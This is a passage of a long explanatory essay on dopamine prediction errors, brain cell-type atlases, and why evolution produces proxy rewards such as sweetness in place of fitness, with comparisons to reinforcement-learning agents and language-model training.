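Some dopamine signals may have little to do with reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) trained mice to choose a side depending on a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum reflected how unexpected the mouse's own movement was. If a mouse turned left after a high note when it had a 30% chance of doing so, the action prediction error would be 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Once it turned left after that note 90% of the time, the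 error for turning left would be 0.1.

This signal strengthens whatever the mouse repeatedly does after a sound, whether or not the action brings a reward. It could not teach a mouse which side gives a reward on its own, but combined with an ordinary reward prediction error, it could turn a successful choice into a stable habit. If this is right, the brain uses dopamine for at least two kinds of learning, and a single theory of what dopamine signals may be too simple.

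### Evidence from the circuit itself

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* defends the standard theory by examining how dopamine neurons connect to cells in one part of the striatum. Dopamine release there strengthens the cells' responses to sights and sounds that came just before it. The cells also influence the dopamine neurons, forming a loop.

When the experimenters activated the striatal cells, the dopamine neurons responded mainly to changes in the cells' activity. They also responded to steady activity in a way that matches the formula for prediction error. Suppose the cells' activity represents a value that jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there, with a discount of 0.9 and no reward. The first error is 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Each later error is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, because the predicted reward is not getting closer. If the value were 20, the steady error would be −2.

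The experimenters found this pattern. During long trains of pulses, the dopamine response settled below its normal level, and it settled lower when the pulses came faster. This is strong evidence that the circuit can compute a temporal-difference error. It doesn't show whether this error explains all of an animal's behaviour, which is the question Jeong's and Coddington's results address.

### Brains, game-playing agents and language models

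Even if the prediction-error theory is broadly right, a brain differs from current AI systems in other ways. A deep reinforcement-learning agent, such as DeepMind's Atari-playing system or AlphaZero, is a neural network with many layers that learns from reward. The table compares how brains and AI systems usually work, though both kinds of AI system have exceptions.

| | Brain | Deep reinforcement-learning agent | Reward-trained language model |
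|---|---|---|---|
| Where is reward computed? | Inside the brain; Byrnes's model places this in the hypothalamus and brainstem | In a program outside the agent, such as the rules of a game | In a separate network or an automatic checker |
| How many training signals? | Many, with differences between cells and regions | Usually one reward at each step | Usually one score for a whole answer |
| Does it learn a value function? | Probably, though some neuroscientists dispute what dopamine shows | Usually | Only with some training methods |
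| Does planning use the values? | Probably, but the mechanism is uncertain | In AlphaZero, yes; in the Atari system, there is no planning | Usually not |
| Does learning stop? | No, although it changes with age | Usually, when developers finish training | The weights usually stay fixed after release |

Some, but not all, methods of training language models use a value function. Proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI used for early chatbots, normally trains one, called a critic, alongside the language model. The critic estimates the final score from the text so far, and training strengthens the choices that led to a higher score than the critic's estimate.

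Group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does not use a critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the method uses their average score in place of a learned prediction. If one of four answers to a maths problem is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. The method then rescales these differences and makes the words of the correct answer more likely.

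In its simplest form, this gives every word of an answer the same credit, including any wrong turns the model later corrected. A critic's estimate of the expected score could in principle fall at the wrong turn and rise again after the correction, much as the value of the light rises before any juice arrives. But training a good critic for long texts is difficult and uses a lot of memory. Leading companies publish few details of how they train their newest models, so outsiders can't tell how often they use critics.

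If Coddington and colleagues are right that mice improve their behaviour directly, a language model trained without a critic would be more like an animal than it first appears. But the model would still receive one score for an answer that may be thousands of words long, whereas a mouse gets a stream of signals while it acts.

### Prediction errors inside language models

A language model might also contain something like a value function that nobody deliberately trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Demircan and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 70B three simple tasks in which it had to learn from rewards described in its prompt. Its weights did not change during the tasks, so it could learn only by using the text in the prompt.

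The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Some of the features closely matched the errors that a temporal-difference learner would have made on the same tasks. Interfering with these features disrupted the model's estimates of how much reward each action would bring, which suggests that the model was using the features.

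Llama acquired these features while learning only to predict text, possibly because people's writing contains many records of trial and error, and keeping track of surprises helps to predict what someone will do next. A model could then compute a prediction error because doing so helps it predict text, as computing the rules of grammar does.

Dopamine seems to work quite differently. In the rat experiments, activating dopamine neurons changed how the animals behaved on later days, whereas Llama's features affected its answers within one prompt and would not carry over to a new conversation. The features also concerned whatever reward the prompt described, so finding them doesn't show that the model wants reward or has any goal of its own.

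### From similar learning to similar goals

Dabney and Kurth-Nelson argue that finding distributional learning in the brain should make people more confident that AI research is on the right track. This is reasonable as an argument about learning methods. The brain learns well, so a method it uses probably works outside the laboratory and in combination with other abilities. But the evidence is weaker than it looks if researchers search the brain mainly for algorithms they already know, because they may overlook methods that nobody has invented yet.

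The resemblance doesn't offer similar reassurance about goals, because the formula for prediction error works with any reward. For example, a machine could copy the dopamine system perfectly and still be rewarded according to a company's bank balance.

Similar learning does matter to Byrnes's proposal in another way, because if engineers ever identified the innate rewards behind kindness, they would be moving them from one learning system to another. A child gets these rewards over years of contact with other people, and many separate signals may shape what she learns from them. A language model that got a single score for kindness at the end of each answer could learn something else, such as how to sound kind. Even if engineers copied the reward function exactly, they might therefore need a learner that resembles the brain in the timing and variety of its signals, as well as in its formula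 for prediction error.

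## How much of the brain's reward function is written in the genes

Anyone copying the brain's innate rewards into a machine would first need to know how many there are. If the human reward function consists of a few dozen simple rules, researchers might work them out from experiments or devise something similar themselves. If it has thousands of special cases, each left over from a past danger or opportunity, nobody could write it by hand. Developers would have to extract it from the brain or run their own search for a reward function in place of evolution's.

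Patel suggested to Marblestone that the reward function evolution produced may be equivalent to a thousand lines of computer code, with a reward on each line. A programmer could type that much in a few days, but only after finding out what the lines should be. Even 100 yes-or-no choices about what to reward allow more than a million trillion trillion combinations, so a short reward function could still be very hard to discover without a brain to copy it from.

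### Counting kinds of cell

Neuroscientists can't yet determine a brain's reward rules by examining it, but they can count its cell types. An animal's cells carry nearly identical genes, but each type of cell uses a different selection of them. A gene in use produces RNA, so researchers can sequence the RNA in a single cell to find out which genes it is using. Software then groups cells with similar RNA into clusters, and researchers treat each cluster as a likely cell type.

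In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) did this for the whole mouse brain. They also measured 500 genes in 59 thin slices of one brain to locate each cell type. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) sequenced cell nuclei from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. They kept splitting their clusters as long as at least three genes distinguished the resulting parts.

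Kimberly Siletti and colleagues made an atlas of the human brain using tissue from about 100 places in it, and the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* gives the atlas's totals. The tissue came from three dead men, according to Scientific American, plus a piece of one woman's motor cortex. With so few donors, the atlas can show little about how people differ.

| Atlas | Cells or nuclei | Types | Where neurons vary most |
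|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, mouse | About 4 million | 5,322 | Hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain |
| Langlieb and colleagues, mouse | 4.4 million | 4,998 | Midbrain, then hypothalamus, pons and medulla |
| Siletti and colleagues, human | More than 3 million | 461 clusters, divided into 3,313 subclusters | Brainstem and hypothalamus |

The midbrain, pons and medulla together make up the brainstem, so all three atlases found the most variety in the regions that Byrnes calls the steering subsystem. Yao and colleagues sampled far more cells from the cerebral cortex than from these regions, which should have made rare cortical types easier to find. Yet all the cortical neurons that use the transmitter glutamate, including those in the hippocampus and olfactory areas, fell into 517 clusters, compared with 1,431 for the corresponding group in the midbrain and hindbrain, which also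 includes the dopamine and serotonin neurons. Siletti told Axios, in *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023), that her team was "a bit surprised" by the human result and that it probably reflects the complexity of the brainstem's circuitry.

The total numbers of clusters are less reliable than their distribution across brain regions. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* (French, Suresh and Gillis, 2025) compared the two mouse atlases and found only 2,009 pairs of clusters that were each other's best match, about two-fifths of each total. The atlases agreed much better on which regions have many clusters and which have few, with a correlation of 0.91. Several groups of brainstem neurons matched better than average, but the hypothalamus, where Byrnes expects to find many of the circuits for social reactions, matched poorly.

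The counts differ even for dopamine neurons, which neuroscientists have studied for decades. Yao and colleagues divided those in the main midbrain group into 39 clusters, while Langlieb and colleagues divided those in the whole brain into 13. The number of types depends on how finely researchers choose to divide the cells.

### Reading the cells as a reward function

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that the brainstem and hypothalamus have so many cell types because they hold a large reward function. Both also worked on the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. It also doesn't independently support Byrnes, because they took the idea of the two subsystems from him and thank him for help with the writing.

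One proposal is that the two subsystems grow in different ways. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum grow by adding copies of the same small units, much as an engineer can add layers to a neural network with almost no new code. Whether a piece of cortex handles faces or music, for example, depends mostly on its inputs and what it has learned. Growth by copying could explain how the human cortex became twice the size of the chimpanzee cortex in only 6 million years.

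The steering subsystem instead has to handle a long list of unrelated problems, such as thirst, nausea and mating. Chen and Macosko compare it to software that applies a tax code, in which programmers have to write each special case separately. They express the difference as a power law:

number of cell types = constant × (number of neurons)^exponent

The number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons if the exponent is below 1 (sublinear growth) and faster if it is above 1 (superlinear growth). For example, with invented exponents of 0.2 for the learning subsystem and 1.2 for the steering subsystem, ten times as many neurons would come with about 1.6 times as many types in the learning subsystem and about 16 times as many in the steering subsystem.

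The sublinear half of this claim fits the atlases well, but the superlinear half is harder to explain. If each new problem adds a small circuit with its own cell types, doubling the number of circuits should roughly double both the neurons and the types, which is an exponent of 1. Superlinear growth requires larger regions to have fewer neurons of each type, and it isn't obvious why a list of special cases would produce that. The cell counts also compare regions within the mouse brain, so they are only indirect evidence of what happened as brains grew during evolution.

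A special case needs its own type of cell because, as Marblestone explained to Patel, a circuit that works without learning needs genes to specify which neurons connect. The genes most likely do this by giving different neurons different surface proteins, so that a neuron of one type forms a connection when it touches a neuron of another. The cortex doesn't need most of this genetic specification because learning adjusts its connections.

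Some experiments link particular cells to particular drives. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating specific groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or the urge to breathe. In a few patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus caused despair or shame. But an electrode affects many kinds of cell at once, so the human cases don't show that shame has its own cell type.

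Chen and Macosko suggest that the AI alignment problem may partly be one of under-specification, since developers build powerful learners without anything like the brain's many opposing drives. If they are right, a short list of rewards would leave out a great deal.

### Breathing, swallowing and other reflexes

Many cells in the brainstem have functions other than reward. Chen and Macosko count swallowing as one of hundreds of inborn behaviours that the steering subsystem controls. To produce it, a circuit in the medulla has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order, coordinate them with breathing so that food does not enter the airway, and take account of what is in the mouth and stomach.

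An animal could have this entire circuit without getting any reward for swallowing. Other neurons in these regions regulate body temperature, move the eyes or pass on signals from the skin. Dopamine neurons also add to the variety of cell types in the midbrain, but on the standard theory they signal errors in predicting reward and do not determine what is rewarding. So counting cell types does not give the number of reward terms, and a few dozen rewards among many hundreds of reflexes would fit the atlases about as well as a thousand rewards.

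One reward might also need several cell types. A rule that makes water rewarding to a thirsty animal could use one type to sense that the body is short of water, another to detect water in the mouth and a third to combine the two signals. Conversely, a reward can change without any new cell type. Chen and Macosko point out that puberty, body fat and social rank alter the strength of innate drives. These adjustments are part of the reward function, but a count of cell types doesn't include them.

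It is also uncertain how specialised the neuron types are. Chen and Macosko call those in the brainstem and hypothalamus "highly discrete" and "bespoke". But Yao and colleagues found that types within the hypothalamus, midbrain or hindbrain resemble one another more closely than types within the cortex do. A small difference between types could still matter, since one surface protein might be enough to change a neuron's connections. It could also mean that the software has divided neurons that vary gradually into separate types.

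Some of the variety may also come from embryonic development. Hindbrain cells use different genes depending on where along the body's axis they formed, and the human clusters largely follow the cells' developmental origins. Two clusters may therefore differ because their cells formed in different places, even if those cells now have similar functions. Only experiments on what the cells do could distinguish between these explanations.

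### What fits in a genome

The size of the genome sets a limit on everything inborn. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which is 2 bits of information, so the total is

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes.

Patel put the size of the human genome at 3 gigabytes, which would be right if each base pair took a whole byte. Whatever its exact size, only part of the genome concerns the brain. Marblestone pointed out that people share many genes with yeast, because any cell has to obtain energy, recycle its waste and divide.

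The neuroscientist Anthony Zador applied this limit to the brain's wiring in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). A human brain has very roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need 3,700 trillion bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador called this constraint the genomic bottleneck. In his view, evolution has compressed a great deal of useful behaviour into rules for wiring the brain, which let animals do much of what they need soon after birth.

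The bottleneck rules out an inborn copy of an adult's knowledge, but it hardly limits the reward function. If each reward takes a 50-character line of code, at one byte per character, a thousand rewards would take 50 kilobytes, less than a hundredth of 1% of the genome. Just 1% of the genome would hold 150,000 such lines. Genes do not store rules as text, so a reward could take up much more or less space than this. But the estimate leaves so much room that it is consistent with both Patel's thousand lines and a list a hundred times longer.

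A better estimate would count only the genes that make one part of the steering subsystem different from another. Marblestone suggested comparing the amount of DNA that does this with the amount that distinguishes areas of the cortex, such as visual from auditory. He expects the steering subsystem to need far more, because the cortex reuses the same genes from area to area. Marblestone didn't know how many letters of DNA the steering subsystem needs when Patel asked him.

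### Can genes point at a learned idea?

The genome needs a way to specify what a reward is for, as well as room to encode it. Byrnes argues, in the case of the visual cortex, that genes can't specify connections to neurons whose content is learned. Alex Turner applied this point to human values in *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022). For example, genes can't attach fear directly to the neurons that represent death. Turner concluded that genes probably influence such values only indirectly, through simple rewards and the learning they drive.

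If Turner is right, the innate part of human values must consist of things that inborn sensors can detect. That would make it easier to copy, since a developer would not need to define friendship in code. The learned values would also depend heavily on the learner and its experience. Turner's argument, like Byrnes's model, depends on the disputed assumption that the cortex learns from scratch.

Animals have inborn detectors for some useful things. Newborn babies, some only minutes old, turn further to follow a face-like pattern than one with the same features jumbled, even though they have had almost no chance to learn what faces look like. However, the detector may be very crude. Some later experiments suggest that part of the effect is a general preference for patterns with more detail in the upper half. Genes could plausibly build a detector for such patterns, and it would pick out faces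 most of the time because faces are what babies usually see at close range.

Chicks have both a crude detector and a rule for learning. Soon after hatching, a chick learns to recognise a conspicuous moving object and follows it from then on, a process called imprinting. The object is normally the mother, but experimenters have made chicks imprint on balls and boxes. Chicks raised in the dark also tend to prefer a stuffed hen to one with its parts scrambled, and the head and neck seem to matter most. The genes can provide a rough preference for hen-like things and a period in which the chick becomes attached to what it sees. In a farmyard this usually leads the chick to its mother, even though the genes can't describe a particular hen.

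These findings are compatible with Turner's argument, since the detectors respond to simple features and learning supplies the rest. They also show that a few inborn rules can produce a strong attachment to something the genes don't specify. A list of what chicks care about might include thousands of different hens, although a single rule would cover them all.

### The rats and the salt

An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge comes closer to the problem of learned ideas. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), they taught rats that one lever appeared before a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth and another before sugar water. The rats found the salt disgusting and learned to keep away from its lever.

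The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies short of salt for the first time. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it. They had not yet tasted salt in this condition, so they could not have learned that it was now pleasant.

A learner with only a stored value for the lever would have had to try the salt again first, so the rats must have learned that this lever means salt. An inborn rule could then make the expected taste attractive or repulsive depending on the body's needs:

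| | Learned expectation | Inborn response to salt | Effect on the rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough salt in the body | Lever means salt | Bad | Avoids the lever |
| Short of salt | Lever means salt | Good | Approaches the lever |

Ordinary planning doesn't fully explain the result either. A rat could use a model of its surroundings to predict that salt would follow, but it had only ever found that salt unpleasant, so it needed an evaluation of the salt that it had never experienced. One of Byrnes's thought assessors, trained to predict the taste of salt, would provide that evaluation by sending its prediction to circuits that already respond to the body's need for salt.

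Levers played no part in rats' evolution, yet an innate drive immediately controlled the rats' response to one. Turner's word "directly" is very important here, because the genes did not have to specify which neurons represented the lever. Learning had connected those neurons to a taste for which rats have an inborn sensor. It is much less certain that the same method works for shame or loyalty, since nobody has found a sensor for either that is as simple as the one for salt.

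### Measuring the reward function

An experiment on mice could give a much better estimate of the reward function's size than a count of cell types. Researchers would activate one type of neuron in the hypothalamus or brainstem whenever a mouse entered the left side of its cage. If the mouse later spent more time there, the neurons would have contributed to a reward, and if it spent less, to a penalty. Neurons that only made the mouse swallow or blink should not change where it chose to go. The researchers would repeat this for every type of neuron they could reach.

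Next, the researchers would have to work out which cell types contribute to the same reward. If activating one type no longer affected the mouse when they silenced another, the two would probably be part of the same circuit. Recordings during the mouse's ordinary life could then show what activates each circuit, such as cold, an empty stomach or the smell of a stranger.

The final step would be to find the shortest set of rules that predicts the mouse's rewards in new situations. Suppose that 10 rules predicted 60% of the variation, 100 predicted 90% and 1,000 predicted 91%. About 100 rules would describe most of the mouse's reward function, however many cell types carried them out. If the predictions kept improving up to 10,000 rules, writing a similar function by hand would look infeasible.

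The main practical difficulty is reaching one cell type at a time. Langlieb and colleagues could identify 93% of their cell types, each by a small set of genes, typically three, and researchers can use such genes to target cells. But French and colleagues found that the published marker genes often fitted a neighbouring cluster better than the intended one. An experimenter relying on them might activate several types together and mistake their combined effect for a single reward.

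The researchers would also need to match their stimulation to natural levels, as in the dopamine experiments. They would have to include rewards that depend on learning, which a mouse alone in a cage might never experience. Mice raised in groups, with familiar companions and rivals, would give a fairer test. Nobody could do the full experiment on people, so the count would leave out any social drives that people have and mice lack.

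## Why selection builds proxy rewards instead of a desire for fitness

Animals' innate rewards seem to be for things like food, warmth and safety, not for inclusive fitness itself. Although selection favours whatever raises fitness, computer scientists and economists have separately worked out that an animal that wanted fitness itself would usually do worse than one that wants food and sex. It would know too little about what leads to fitness, and it would not live long enough to find out.

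### Fruit, leaves and something sweeter

Suppose an animal can eat either sweet fruit or leaves. Fruit adds 10 units to its fitness nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 9 per meal. Leaves always add 4. The animal has inherited a reward of 1 for sweetness and none for the taste of leaves, so after trying each food once, it sticks to fruit. Over 100 meals, it gains about 900 units of fitness, compared with 400 from leaves, without needing any idea of what fitness is.

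Now a third food appears, twice as sweet as the fruit but worth nothing.

| Food | Reward | Average fitness per meal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 0 | 4 |
| Fruit | 1 | 9 |
| New food | 2 | 0 |

The animal tries the new food, learns that it brings the most reward and eats it at every meal. Its fitness gain falls to 0. Choosing among the three foods at random would have earned it about 433 units of fitness in 100 meals, so the animal now does worse than if it had learned nothing.

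Selection may keep the reward for sweetness anyway. The animal still gets an average of 9 at meals where the new food isn't available, so it does better than a leaf-eater as long as the new food appears at fewer than five meals in nine. Selection can therefore favor a proxy that fails very often. A mutant that disliked extreme sweetness would do better still, and real animals' sense of sweetness has changed with their diets.

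Suppose instead that the animal's only reward comes from having young, and that each unit of fitness stands for a thousandth of a birth. A season of 100 fruit meals then brings 0.9 young on average, and a season of leaves brings 0.4. If births happen independently and at random, and the animal compares one season on each food, fruit produces more young only 46% of the time. The two seasons tie 38% of the time, and leaves produce more 16% of the time. The animal would need about 16 seasons on each food to have a 95% chance of having more young in the fruit seasons. That is 3,200 meals, compared with two for an animal rewarded for sweetness, and nothing else in its life could change in the meantime.

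Few animals live that long, and diet is only one of many things they have to learn about. A reward for inclusive fitness would be even less useful, because the animal would also have to work out how many of its relatives' young exist because of its help. Nor could an animal learn from a fatal mistake, such as getting too close to a venomous snake, because it would be dead before the mistake affected how many young it had.

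*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) summarises a general version of this argument that the economist Arthur Robson made in 2001. People and animals in new surroundings have to learn from experience which foods are most useful. If they valued only descendants, they would learn from a very small sample. Valuing certain nutrients as well gives them much more to learn from.

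### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the question into one that a computer can answer. They keep two measures separate. A fitness function scores the agent's whole life, and the agent does not learn from it directly. A reward function supplies the numbers that the agent does learn from. If F is the fitness function and h is the history of everything that happens to the agent in one life, the best reward function is

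R* = argmax over R of E[F(h)], where h is the life of an agent that learns from R.

"Argmax over R" means the reward function that maximizes the quantity that follows, and E means the average over many lives in different surroundings. Finding R* is called the optimal reward problem. R* can never do worse than rewarding fitness directly, because that is one of the candidates. We need experiments to find out whether any other reward does better.

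Their first simulated world was a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one life to the next. Eating satisfied the agent's hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one won:

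| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. That row penalises thirst by 0.04, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and the size of the penalty was important. If being free of thirst was too rewarding, the agent stayed well watered but did not eat often enough.

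In a second world, food was inside boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function penalized a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half open, so the agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. When food appeared, the agent already knew where to go, whereas an agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning then. Singh and colleagues compare the early period to play, which may similarly prepare young animals for tasks they do not face yet.

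*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reports the largest difference in a third world. A bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor, but the bird cannot see a worm before reaching it. The bird plans with a model of its surroundings that takes no account of where the bird has already looked.

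| Reward function | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best found | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating worms usually got stuck, because its model kept predicting worms in places where it had found them before. Moving at random worked much better. The best reward function weighted novelty far more heavily than eating, with 0.989 for doing things the bird had not done recently in the same place and 0.147 for eating. This kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor, and it ate more than 370 times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating.

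These worlds are tiny, and the researchers chose which features the rewards could depend on partly by guessing what would help. The experiments show that a proxy can beat the real objective by a wide margin, but not how often this happens in nature.

### The gap depends on the learner

The example of the forgetful bird suggests that a proxy makes up for something the learner lacks. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by letting the bird see the worm from anywhere and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. Finding a worm could take up to eight steps.

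A bird that did not plan at all moved at random, so no reward could help it. A bird that planned eight or more steps ahead did as well as possible with a reward for eating alone. For birds in between, adding a reward for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

The researchers also gave a bird the memory it lacked in the earlier experiment, so that it could keep track of where it had looked. Rewarded only for eating, this bird ate 0.115 worms per step. The forgetful bird ate almost none with that reward, but its best reward function raised this to 0.075, about two-thirds of what the bird with memory ate.

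In another world, the shortest route to the worm passed through a dark room where the bird could not tell two squares apart. When rewarded for eating, the bird repeatedly went in and came out on the side it had entered, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward function penalised places where the model made errors, which looks somewhat like a fear of the dark, although nothing in the room was dangerous. With this reward, the bird took the longer route and ate more than six times as many worms.

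Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner with no limits would never benefit from a reward that differed from the designer's goal. Their five experiments fit this idea but do not prove it.

### Leaving the search to selection

In all these experiments, a program scored each reward function against a fitness measure the researchers had written. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether creatures could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. Their simulated creatures lived among predators and edible plants. Each creature inherited initial tendencies to act and an evaluator, which rated its situation as better or worse. During its life, it learned to act in ways its evaluator rated highly. Evaluators changed only between generations, as creatures with harmful ones left fewer young.

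Ackley and Littman compared simulated populations that evolved, learned, did both, or did neither. Those that did both survived to the end of the simulation more often than those that only learned or only evolved. Learning alone is little help to a creature whose evaluator rates the wrong things highly, since it only gets better at pursuing them. Evolution is slow, and without learning it can't adjust a creature's behaviour to the particular place where it lives.

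Singh and colleagues point out that these evaluators were closer to inherited value functions than to primary rewards. The experiment still shows that an inner standard can evolve without anyone choosing it. However, the success of a whole population is weaker evidence about any particular reward than a direct comparison of thousands of rewards.

### Evolution as an employer

Economists reached a similar conclusion by studying the relationship between a "principal", who wants a result, and an "agent", who acts on the principal's behalf, such as a shop's owner and its manager. The slides *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) treat natural selection as the principal and the individual as the agent. Unlike an employer, who can change only what a manager gets paid for, selection can change what the individual enjoys.

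Evolution and the individual each supply only part of the information needed to choose well. Inherited tastes reflect how a kind of food affected fitness over many generations, while the individual can see whether a lion is standing next to the food today. The best utility function, which acts as the reward function here, has to combine both kinds of information. According to the slides, an action's utility should not depend only on its value for fitness.

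Samuelson and Swinkels show why with a simple model.

1. An animal can eat some food or leave it. It survives to breed with probability p if it eats and q if it does not.
2. The animal has imperfect estimates of p and q.
3. Surviving to breed is worth 1 to it, and the act of eating brings an extra utility of y. It eats if its estimate of p, plus y, is greater than its estimate of q.
4. If p and q really are equal on average whenever the animal thinks they are, the best y is 0. Wanting to survive and breed is then enough.
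5. If the animal's judgement is off in those close cases, some other value of y leads to more survival.

In one of their examples, the animal always knows p, its chance of surviving if it eats the food, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its chance of surviving without the food, q, is always 1/3, but its estimate of q is a random number between 0 and 1. If eating brings no utility, the animal survives 50% of the time. The best utility for eating is 1/3, which raises survival to 52.5%. An animal that knew q would survive 55.6% of the time. A liking for food therefore restores a little under half of the survival the animal loses by not knowing q.

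In this model, the separate reward for an action, y, corrects an error in the animal's beliefs, so its size is a poor guide to how much the action matters for fitness. An animal that likes sex and already knows which behaviour leads to it needs no separate reward for courtship. Moths apparently do need an urge to fly towards light, because they can't work out that doing so helps them meet other moths.

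Selection could in principle improve the beliefs instead, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this is much harder. If carrots help an animal leave more young, animals that like carrots slightly more will do better, however complicated the reason. To build in the reason, selection would have to produce a brain that understands vitamin A, the parts of the body it affects and the effect of each part on reproduction. Even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands of pages, and Samuelson and Swinkels suspect that this knowledge would still be less useful than our tastes.

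The same approach may explain some rewards that look like mistakes. Many people find a steak in front of them harder to resist than one in a shop's freezer. Samuelson and Swinkels suppose that our ancestors could judge fairly well whether a hunting trip was too dangerous, but not whether they could safely skip a meal, since famine might come the next year. A very strong liking for steak would have made them hunt on dangerous days. A moderate liking, plus some discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten, gives better results both when deciding whether to hunt and when food is at hand. On this account, the temptation is unpleasant but part of a good design for an animal with incomplete information.

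*The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, by Robson and Samuelson (2011), gives a similar explanation for why people expect choices to make them happier than they do. Rewards that adjust to what someone has already experienced may be useful, but a person who foresaw those adjustments might make worse choices between the present and the future. The problem is smaller if the utility that guides a choice differs from the utility the person later experiences.

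These models show what selection would favour under certain assumptions about what animals know. They are weaker as accounts of how our desires actually evolved, because it is usually possible to explain whatever people want by proposing a gap in our ancestors' knowledge.

### When a means becomes an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding the means to a goal can go badly wrong. The results above seem to recommend doing so, because water in the first simulated world and calories in the real one are both means to fitness.

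Their example has three situations, which we can picture as an animal waiting, digging and eating. The animal waits about 100 steps for a chance to dig and gets no reward while it waits. Digging gives a reward of −1. On the next step it can eat what it found, for a reward of 100, and then the wait begins again. A full cycle takes about 102 steps and gives a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step.

Now suppose a designer notices that digging leads to food and changes the reward for it from −1 to 5. An animal that digs and eats as before gets 105 per cycle, or 1.03 per step, while one that keeps digging and never takes the food gets 5 per step. A learner that maximises the new reward therefore digs forever. By the original measure it loses 1 per step, which is the worst possible result. Even a reward of 1 for digging would have caused this.

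The example is so fragile because the animal can't often return to the really good situation, but can stay as long as it likes in one that is useful only as a step towards the good one.

Marklund and colleagues mainly study reward functions that developers learn from people's choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. In a common method, people compare short stretches of behaviour, and developers assume that they consider only the rewards within each stretch. But people also think about what will probably happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each stretch is a single step and there is unlimited data, the learned reward function equals the person's value function apart from a constant. The method then treats everything that leads to a good outcome as good in itself. With longer stretches, it learns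 a mixture of reward and value.

The proof that this leads to disaster covers only the three-situation example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in many more realistic settings but leave a general theorem for future work.

The simulations by Singh and colleagues avoided this trap because their search scored each reward function by how much the agent ended up eating. Some of the 3,240 candidates produced agents that overvalued water, and those candidates scored lower. Natural selection also tests rewards by their final results, but only in conditions that animals have lived in, so it doesn't protect against a new food that is sweeter than fruit. A developer who rewards a useful step without measuring the outcome lacks even the protection that selection gives.

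### Selection without a fixed objective

The optimal reward problem requires a fitness function that stays fixed during the search. Hamidi and Deacon object that natural selection has no such function, because organisms escape competition by moving into new niches and change their surroundings as they do so. Grass and grasshoppers both persist, and no common scale ranks one above the other. On this view, survival is more like a threshold to meet than a quantity to maximise.

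They make a related point about drives. An animal must keep its body temperature and blood acidity within survivable limits, and gains nothing by pushing them further and further in one direction. Such limits can be impossible to express as a single number for the animal to maximise on average. Suppose that a day's foraging brings 10 units of food and a 4% risk of death, and staying at home brings neither. An animal that must keep its average risk to 2% should forage on half of its days. If its reward is food minus a penalty for risk, the best policy is to forage every day when the penalty is small and never when it is large. When the penalty exactly offsets the food, foraging and staying at home are equally rewarding, so the animal has no reason to forage on half of its days rather than any other share.

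Real animals may often avoid this problem, because foraging when hungry and resting when full can also keep the average down. Hamidi and Deacon accept that a single reward can depend on the animal's state. Their argument shows more convincingly that some goals can't be expressed as a single number than that animals have such goals.

None of this refutes the explanation of proxy rewards, because a liking for sweetness only had to give animals an advantage over their neighbours. Singh and colleagues likewise say they care about such advantages, not absolute optimality.

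### What changes for a less limited learner

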